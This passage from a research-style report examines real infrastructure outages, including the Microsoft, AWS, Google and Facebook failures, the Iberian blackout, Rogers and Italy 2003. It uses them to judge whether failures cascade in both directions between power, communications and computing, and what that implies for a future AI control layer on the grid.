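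But insured losses leave out much of the harm. Policies that cover a supplier's outage often start to pay only after 8 to 12 hours, and some don't cover failures that no attacker caused. Hinton (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods* that claims will also depend on proof of lost income. Bolivar (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage costs likely to stay with businesses* that Morningstar DBRS therefore expects businesses to bear much of the cost. If 100 million office workers each lost half an hour, at a cost of $40 an hour, the loss would be $2 billion, and insurers might pay for almost none of it.

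Insured losses jump when an outage outlasts the policy's waiting period. If that period is 12 hours, the insurer pays nothing for an 11-hour outage, so a record based on claims would miss most short failures of a hub.

### Cascade or shared loss

If 1,000 companies lose email because one gateway fails, each suffers a direct loss, and the total can be huge without any cascade between them. In a cascade between sectors, an organization that doesn't use the hub stops because one of the hub's users has stopped. None of the accounts of these three outages documents such a cascade.

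Smaller effects reached people one step beyond the users, because organizations they relied on had lost a supplier. People who called companies that run their call centers on Amazon Connect heard busy tones. Patients waited longer for procedures, and a judge in Manchester sent jurors home. There is no report that these disruptions stopped anything else.

Failures did cascade inside the hubs. At Amazon, the loss of the database prevented server launches, the backlog of launches disrupted the load balancers, and this disrupted call centers and other services. At Microsoft, failure spread from server to server through displaced traffic. The services inside one cloud company depend on one another constantly, with no batteries or manual procedures between them to buffer failures. A model that treats each data center as an independent node with one partner in each outside network would miss these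 internal dependencies, through which most of the failure spread.

Outside the hub, dependence runs one way and extends only to the users and those they serve. The users did affect Microsoft's hub, because their waiting requests overloaded its servers during each restart. This is not a dependency link, since the gateway didn't need its users in order to work, but it means a hub may recover more slowly the more its users need it, unless it can turn some of them away. Engineers at Amazon also had to limit incoming work before recovery could proceed.

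The lack of observed failures spreading from one sector to another is only weak evidence that none would spread with an AI layer. The Amazon and Microsoft outages lasted about 15 and 24 hours, and many organizations can postpone work for a day, but a longer failure could outlast those grace periods. Failures that spread between sectors are also easy to miss. A factory that runs short of parts because its supplier never received an order may blame the supplier and never learn that the gateway failed.

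Some harm also spread without any dependency. Hinton reports that within a day, Microsoft was seeing phishing emails that exploited the confusion. If an attacker exploited one failure to cause another, the two failures would be connected without a dependency link.

### The other American failures of mid-November

Pavithran's *First emails, then flights and banks* lists several failures in other sectors that followed the Microsoft outage. At first glance, they looked like a cascade from computing to aviation to finance.

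- On November 13, a failure in the air traffic control system halted takeoffs across the United States for about four hours.
- On the same day, customers of Workday, which supplies payroll and personnel software, had trouble reaching it.
- On November 16, JPMorgan Chase customers reported delayed transactions, some of them involving other banks, and a systemwide outage at United Airlines briefly held up departures.
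- On November 17, CNN reported that an internal network at the National Security Agency was down.

The two largest failures had unrelated stated causes. Microsoft blamed a software defect in its email gateway, while Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the aviation failure occurred because an aging system had become overloaded. Press reports linked the aviation failure to old networking equipment in Arkansas and possibly Texas. There is no official account of air traffic control depending on Microsoft's gateway.

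Natti (2026), in *What's behind the barrage of tech outages?*, doubts that so many failures were a coincidence and raises the possibility of coordinated attacks. Natti writes that three large banks first blamed a technical issue and later admitted that attackers had targeted them. The only detail Natti gives is that attackers reached marketing data held by JPMorgan's outside vendors, which wouldn't explain delayed payments. Even if an attack disrupted the banks, the email and flight failures were attributed to other causes.

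Whether six failures in five days is surprising depends on what counts as a failure. If the country had 30 comparable failures a year at random times, six would fall within five days about once in 480 years. With 100 a year, it would happen about once a year. United's brief delay might not have been counted in a quieter week, and journalists look harder for outages after a big one.

Sources disagree on even basic facts about the week. Pavithran cites a count of about 9,200 canceled flights on November 13, while Natti gives 5,000, plus 10,000 delayed. Early reports of the CrowdStrike crash also mixed it up with a separate outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which had begun a few hours earlier and had already disrupted some US airlines.

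### Gaps in the record

These cases are a biased sample of hub failures. They are well known because they did a lot of damage, whereas a failure that every user absorbed would have left hardly any trace. Their average would therefore overstate the harm from a typical failure. The sample could also understate the worst case, since three outages in less than two and a half years can't show what a once-in-50-years event would look like.

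Coupling strength, q, is a fraction, and these accounts rarely give its numerator or denominator. Suppose 1,000 hospitals lost email and 10 postponed operations. Reporters would find the 10, but few of the other 990 would issue a statement. To estimate q, a researcher would need answers from all 1,000. Natti mentions a case where the number of failures is known. In November 2026, 128 Japanese banks went down together because of trouble at the Shinkin Joint Centre, which provides their shared infrastructure. That count doesn't show whether their customers could still withdraw cash or pay by card.

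The hub companies wrote the most detailed technical accounts themselves. Amazon and Microsoft have records that no outsider has, and both admitted embarrassing mistakes. But their accounts mostly cover servers and software, and include little about what happened to the people who relied on their services.

None of the hubs in these three outages directly controlled physical equipment across several infrastructures, as an AI control layer might. Their failures left organizations without email, records or computing capacity, but didn't cut off instructions to equipment such as generators. The air traffic failure is the closest case, although its network serves a single sector. Communications failed at 17 of the 22 major control centers, but some radio and radar remained, and controllers could still guide the planes already in the air. The authorities kept other planes on the ground until the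 network recovered. Grid operators can't pause in the same way, because generation has to match demand from one second to the next.

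## Observed failures: when power and communications take down computing

The Amazon and Microsoft hubs failed because of their own software, but an AI control layer could also fail because it lost electricity or data connections. The two-way models assume that such a loss would then damage the grid or network where it began. Feedback could also be slower, if power and communications outages delayed each other's repair. Recent failures include well-documented delays of this kind, but hardly any cascades that went on to damage the system where they began.

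### A cable fault in London

On October 20, 2026, a fault in an underground cable cut power to a Google data center in London and disrupted services for about six hours. The site had two power feeds, batteries, generators and a standby connection to the grid. Google Cloud (2026) explains in its incident report why these didn't keep the servers running.

Six days earlier, a routine generator test had revealed problems, and staff had opened the breaker on feed B for repairs. Feed A was therefore carrying the whole site when it failed. A controller should have started the generators, but it checked for voltage on the utility's side of the breakers. Feed B was still live on that side, although its open breaker kept power out of the building, so the controller treated the supply as normal and never sent the start signal. A standby controller did not help because it used the same logic and sensors.

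Staff then tried to switch the site to another supply remotely, but the controller blocked the command because of the same reading.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:53 | Feed A fails and batteries take over |
| 07:00 | Batteries run out and servers lose power |
| 07:09 | Work starts moving automatically to the region's other two zones |
| 07:54 | Staff bring in the standby grid connection |
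| 08:20 | Power returns to the data halls |
| 11:45 | Engineers start readmitting customers' traffic |
| 13:08 | More than 99% of virtual machines are healthy |

The batteries were designed to last about five minutes, but the switch to standby power took an hour. Google has since rewritten its emergency procedure so that staff can finish the manual steps before the batteries run out, and they now practice it twice per shift.

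About 78% of the outage came after power returned to the data halls. The sudden power loss had left storage devices in an uncertain state, and engineers held back other services while the devices recovered. A model in which a data center recovers as soon as its substation does would underestimate the length of this outage by almost five hours.

The failure also spread to the two zones that had kept their power. Work displaced from the failed zone filled their spare capacity, and some regional services stalled because they were still sending requests to that zone. Some customers who had paid for automatic failover didn't get it promptly, and for the AlloyDB database service, the switch started up to 95 minutes late. Vertex AI Workbench, a tool for developing AI models, was among the products that lost resources in the failed zone.

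The two controllers are a small example of common-mode failure. Google planned to check the controllers at its other sites with similar layouts and the same manufacturers, since the mistake could exist there too.

### Who lost service

The evidence is strongest for banks. ABC News' *Google Cloud outage hits UK banks* (2026) says Lloyds, Halifax, HSBC and Revolut reported disruption. According to KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*, a Reuters report, Revolut's status page listed problems with card payments and cash withdrawals, while HSBC said some customers had difficulty accessing its services.

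Haranas also lists courts and hospitals among those affected, without giving details. Reuters mentions NHS England only because users had reported problems on Downdetector, and NHS England did not immediately comment. Royal Mail appeared on the same site but said letters and parcels were being delivered as normal. The German arm of the bank ING also had problems that morning but saw no sign of a link to an outside supplier. A list of every organization with a problem that day would therefore overstate how far the failure spread.

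The failure cascaded across sectors, from the cable to Google to the banks. But there is no report that the loss of computing harmed the grid or delayed the cable's repair. The failure spread in one direction, as it would in a model where the AI layer depends on power but the grid doesn't depend on AI.

Three months earlier, Google had lost a zone in the Netherlands in a similar way. According to a separate report by Google Cloud (2026), a grid fault on July 15 knocked out the cooling system's controller, and one of the backup power units failed to take over. Construction work had already made a redundant source unavailable. The data hall reached 44°C, and the machines had to shut down. The outage lasted 14 hours and 55 minutes, according to w.media's *Electrical fault knocked out Google Cloud's Netherlands zone* (2026). Servers can therefore run for only a limited time after cooling fails,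 even if they still have electricity.

In both cases, part of the backup was out of service because of work on the site. However, incident reports leave out the grid faults that backups handled successfully.

### The Iberian blackout

On April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, shows that three groups of generators in Spain, producing about 2,000 megawatts in total, disconnected within 20 seconds. Generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and caused others to disconnect. The Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A* describes the same chain reaction and found no evidence that a cyberattack caused it.

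The whole grid was down by 12:33:30, about half a minute after the first of the three losses. Communications equipment with working batteries would easily have kept running that long, so a cascade back and forth between power and communications can't explain the collapse. Their dependence on each other mattered in the hours afterward.

Mobile networks weakened as their backup power ran down. GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, a study of Portugal's networks, reports that operators cut energy use while customers were trying to use their phones more than usual. Some operators coped much better than others, and the study estimates that at least tens of thousands more MEO customers probably stayed connected. Service returned to Porto before Lisbon because engineers restarted the grid from north to south.

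Internet traffic fell further and sooner than the state of the networks alone would suggest. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, recorded immediate drops of about 60% in Spain and 50% in Portugal, which grew to about 80% and 90% after five hours. Much of the immediate loss presumably came from homes and offices whose routers had no power. Large data centers mostly kept running on generators, according to trade press reports at the time, so many were working while nearby users couldn't reach them.

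The blackout also seems to have disrupted communications in the Canary Islands, which have their own electricity grids and never lost power. González (2025), in *Phones Ring Again in Spain as Telecommunications Gradually Recover*, reports that the network there collapsed at 22:30 mainland time, ten hours after the blackout began. The islands' phone service probably relied on mainland equipment whose backup power had run out. A map of local power supplies would not show such a dependency. On the mainland, 92% of Vodafone's network nodes were active again by the next morning.

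### Whether lost communications slowed the restart

According to the Spanish government, several distribution companies couldn't operate some of their substations remotely, even after the substations had power and the companies had permission to reconnect customers, so crews had to drive there. The government also reported that control centers had trouble contacting those crews, and that in at least one case the national operator had trouble contacting a distributor's control center.

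heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports similar findings from the European investigation, including communication problems between distributors and large users of the grid. Here the loop did close, though through repair and not through new damage. The power failure weakened communications, and weaker communications delayed the return of power.

Neither investigation reports how much this delayed the restart. Some power plants that were supposed to start without outside electricity failed, and Power Peak Digest mentions lines that disconnected repeatedly. The restart would have taken many hours even with perfect communications. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, says every transmission substation had power by 04:00 the next day and 99.95% of demand was restored by 07:00, eighteen and a half hours after the collapse.

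The delay could vary widely with the number of substations that crews have to visit. Suppose a distributor has ten crews and each visit, including the drive, takes 45 minutes. If remote control fails at 30 substations, the crews need 2 hours and 15 minutes. If it fails at 150, they need more than 11 hours. The number of crews limits how fast the restart can go, and an AI system that planned the restart wouldn't remove that limit unless the system could reach the equipment.

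Repairs slowed but did not stop, so this was milder than the "catch 22" in Danziger and Barabási's model, where neither network can recover. The Spanish and Portuguese grid operators stayed in constant contact, and the French grid supplied electricity for the restart. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026) reports that the European panel called the recovery quite rapid but wanted communications to keep working for at least 24 hours in a widespread outage, which would have covered nearly all of this one.

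Automation could help prevent such a collapse but slow the restart. Spain's operators manually connected the devices that lower voltage, and about 42% of that capacity was unconnected when the final voltage rise began. They had no time to add the rest, but a faster automatic system might have done so. During the restart, the same system would have needed working communication links to the substations. If automation had replaced the crews who could operate the substations by hand, the failed links would have caused a longer delay.

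### When data centers leave the grid

A data center can disturb the grid without failing. On July 10, 2024, a protective device failed on a high-voltage line in Northern Virginia. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, which caused six faults in 82 seconds, and each briefly lowered the local voltage. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, found that data centers using about 1,500 megawatts switched to backup power.

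So many data centers disconnected from the grid together because of their UPS systems. A common setting counts voltage dips and, after three within a minute, switches the servers to backup power until someone reconnects the site by hand. Any one dip would have been harmless. The setting protects an individual data center from an unreliable supply, but when dozens of nearby data centers use it, they can all disconnect at once.

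With so much demand gone, the grid had too much generation. Its frequency rose slightly, to 60.047 hertz, and its voltage reached about 7% above normal before operators lowered it by switching off voltage-supporting equipment. There was no blackout, and the data centers kept running.

Of these cases, this event comes closest to a fast loop between power and computing. A grid fault caused data centers to react, and their reaction disturbed the grid. The loop stopped because the grid could absorb the loss of 1,500 megawatts. A percolation model would miss this event because no node stopped working.

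A power grid might not absorb a very large, sudden loss of demand from data centers. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has calculated that a sudden loss of more than about 2,600 megawatts of demand could push the frequency to an unsafe level. In September 2025, NERC issued an alert recommending that grid companies study how large computing loads behave during faults and set requirements for those loads to stay connected. Making data centers tolerate more voltage dips and staggering their return to the grid would both help.

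ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists rapid voltage increases among the causes of the Iberian blackout, and the panel's slides show that lightly loaded lines contributed to them. If a large cluster of data centers had disconnected during such an increase, the lines would have carried even less power and the voltage would probably have risen faster. This is an inference from how grids behave. The investigators did not report that data centers played this role in Spain.

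To assess this risk, a modeler would need to know how much demand shares a disconnection setting and what kind of dip triggers it, neither of which q measures. Data centers with excellent batteries hardly depend on the grid during a short fault, so their effective q may be close to zero, but the same batteries allow them to disconnect from the grid at the same time.

### Repair tools on the failed network

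A communications company can create a loop within its own business if it needs its network to repair that same network. Facebook had this problem on October 4, 2021. During maintenance, a command disconnected the company's data centers from one another. An audit program should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so. Facebook's DNS servers then disconnected from the Internet because they could no longer reach the data centers.

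Facebook reported that the failure also broke many of the tools engineers would normally have used to investigate it. A separate network for emergency access was down as well. Engineers had to travel to the data centers, where security measures slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours.

Restoring the connection was risky because power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts. The company feared that a sudden return of traffic could damage electrical systems or overload its software, so engineers brought services back gradually, using procedures they had practiced in drills. Those drills had simulated losing a service, a data center or a region, but never the whole network connecting them.

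On July 8, 2022, staff at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telephone and Internet companies, removed a filter from some routers during an upgrade. The central part of the network crashed because the routers then sent it far more information than it could handle. More than 12 million customers lost service, many for about a day.

In a review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, the consultancy Xona Partners found that the network Rogers used to manage its equipment depended on the central network that had failed. Staff also relied on Rogers phones and Internet connections to reach one another. They had to visit sites to gain access, and they took about 14 hours to establish the cause.

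Rogers was also a hub for other sectors. The payment network Interac depended on it, so debit payments and electronic transfers failed across the country. Some people couldn't call emergency services because their phones stayed attached to Rogers' radio signal, which still worked, instead of switching to another company's network. A complete loss of signal would have been safer for those callers. Similarly, invalid responses didn't trigger the fallback at AWS's support center.

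About a quarter of Toronto's traffic signals used Rogers's mobile network. During the outage, the city couldn't adjust them remotely, but they kept running on stored timing plans. Estimating coupling strength from the share of connected signals would have given 0.25 and overstated the dependence, since no signals stopped.

In both failures, a single infrastructure depended on itself for recovery. An AI company could create the same kind of dependency by using its own models to diagnose outages, or by storing its recovery instructions on a system hosted in the data center that failed. A separate management network and phones from another supplier would remove some of these dependencies, provided they shared no equipment with the main network. Facebook's emergency network shows why such a backup needs testing during a simulated total failure.

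### Italy in 2003

Buldyrev and colleagues used the Italian blackout of September 28, 2003, as their example of a cascade between power and communications. But UCTE, the association of European grid operators at the time, described a mainly electrical failure in its official investigation.

1. At 03:01, a power line in Switzerland touched a tree and disconnected.
2. Operators couldn't reconnect it, and a second Swiss line became overloaded.
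3. At 03:25, the second line also touched a tree and disconnected. The remaining lines into Italy overloaded and disconnected within seconds.
4. Italy had been importing a large share of its electricity. Its frequency fell, power plants shut down, and about two and a half minutes later the country was dark.

The main causes UCTE identified were the failed attempt to reconnect the first line, a slow response to the overload, unstable voltages in Italy and poor control of trees. None was a loss of communications caused by the blackout. The telephone worked, but the Swiss operators took about ten minutes to call their Italian counterparts and then requested too small a reduction in imports.

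The timing also counts against a repeated cascade between the two networks. Italy had power until it separated from the rest of Europe, and its grid collapsed within a few minutes, so communications sites with batteries would still have been working. Danziger and Barabási's view that failed communications mainly prolonged the recovery fits this timeline better than the founding paper's account.

The map in that paper illustrates the theory well, but it doesn't record which servers controlled which power stations. Its power network was real, while its communications network was GARR, which connects Italian universities and research centers, rather than the system that operators used to control the grid. The paper linked each Internet server to the nearest power station, an assumption that an earlier study by Rosato and colleagues had used to explore how the two networks might interact.

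This doesn't affect the mathematics. It does weaken the claim that the theory explains a cascade somebody had observed.

### Blackouts that began with lost control

Other blackouts better support the view that control systems matter, although the loss of control in them did not begin with a power failure. In August 2003, a bug disabled alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, nearly two hours before a blackout that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Operators didn't know that the alarms had stopped and missed the signs of trouble as lines disconnected. The joint US-Canadian investigation treated this lack of awareness as one of the causes. Overgrown trees and weak oversight also contributed.

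Chile's blackout of February 2025 began when a protective function acted unexpectedly and opened both circuits of a major transmission line, according to *EAF 089 2025* (2025), the official failure study. The function had been inactive because of a failed communications module. This explanation came from Interchile, which owned the protection equipment. Here, a communications fault helped start a power failure, but the module was part of the grid's own protection system, not a public telephone or computing network.

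During the restart, another Chilean company, Transelec, spent over two hours without the central system it used to monitor and operate its substations. It argued that this didn't delay the return of power because staff at its substations could operate the equipment by hand. The company had an interest in that conclusion, and the staff still needed instructions from the national coordinator.

A power grid can keep running when its operator loses control of it. In January 2004, a flood in a telephone exchange in Rome cut the links that the city's electricity distributor used to monitor and control part of its grid. The main and backup links ran through the same exchange, so both failed. Customers kept their power because nothing else went wrong on the grid while the links were down.

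The Ohio and Rome cases support the Intermediate rule in Korkali and colleagues' simulations, under which a node without communications keeps running but can't help contain a cascade. The harm from losing communications then depends on whether a disturbance happens during the outage. If an AI layer were unavailable for 1% of the year and a grid needed urgent intervention ten times a year at random moments, the two would coincide about once in ten years. Storms that cause both would make this more common.

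### What the Dutch database recorded

Individual cases can't show how often cascades happen. The best-known source on their frequency is a database of failures that TNO, a Dutch research organization, compiled mainly from news reports. *Empirical Findings on Critical Infrastructure Dependencies in Europe* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2009) analyzed 1,749 European failures from the database.

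Of the failures, 501 (29%) were classed as the result of a failure elsewhere, and 268 as the start of a cascade. Of those 268, 146 began in energy and 84 in telecommunications and the Internet. Only 19 began in transport, although 128 transport failures resulted from failures elsewhere. The observed dependencies therefore ran mostly from a few sectors to the rest.

Mutual dependence was rare, and Luiijf and colleagues concluded that it occurred much less often than analysts had assumed in their models. Most cascades were also short. 37 failures, about 7% of those with an outside cause, both resulted from one failure and caused another.

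These counts allow a rough comparison with the theory of the slow stage, where the threshold is reached when each failure causes one other on average. If 29% of recorded failures were recorded as caused by another failure, each failure caused about 0.29 others on average. A process with that average dies out quickly. But the average covers mostly ordinary days, and the theory predicts that it rises as losses accumulate, so these counts don't rule out a rare event in which it passes one.

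News reports also distort the counts. Reporters are more likely to cover a power cut that stops trains than a failed transformer that nobody notices, so cascades may make up too large a share of the database. But return effects are likely to be missing. Reporters can see that phones have stopped working in a blackout, but they can't easily see that a substation stayed off for an extra hour because a control center couldn't reach it.

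A database that relied on the first week's news about the Iberian blackout would probably have recorded a one-way cascade from power to communications. The Spanish committee approved its findings about remote control and communications seven weeks after the blackout, and they take up about one page of a report of more than 180 pages. If researchers detected only one in ten of the effects that run back from communications to power, a recorded rate of 1 in 500 cascades would correspond to an actual rate of 1 in 50. This correction is only an illustration, because no one has measured the detection rate.

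Luiijf and colleagues published their analysis before most companies moved important systems to shared cloud data centers, and long before grid operators could consider using AI assistants. Their count is evidence that the infrastructures of the time rarely formed fast two-way cascades. It can't show how often an AI control layer would form them, because that depends on which substations would stop without AI and whether their operators could still restart them by hand.
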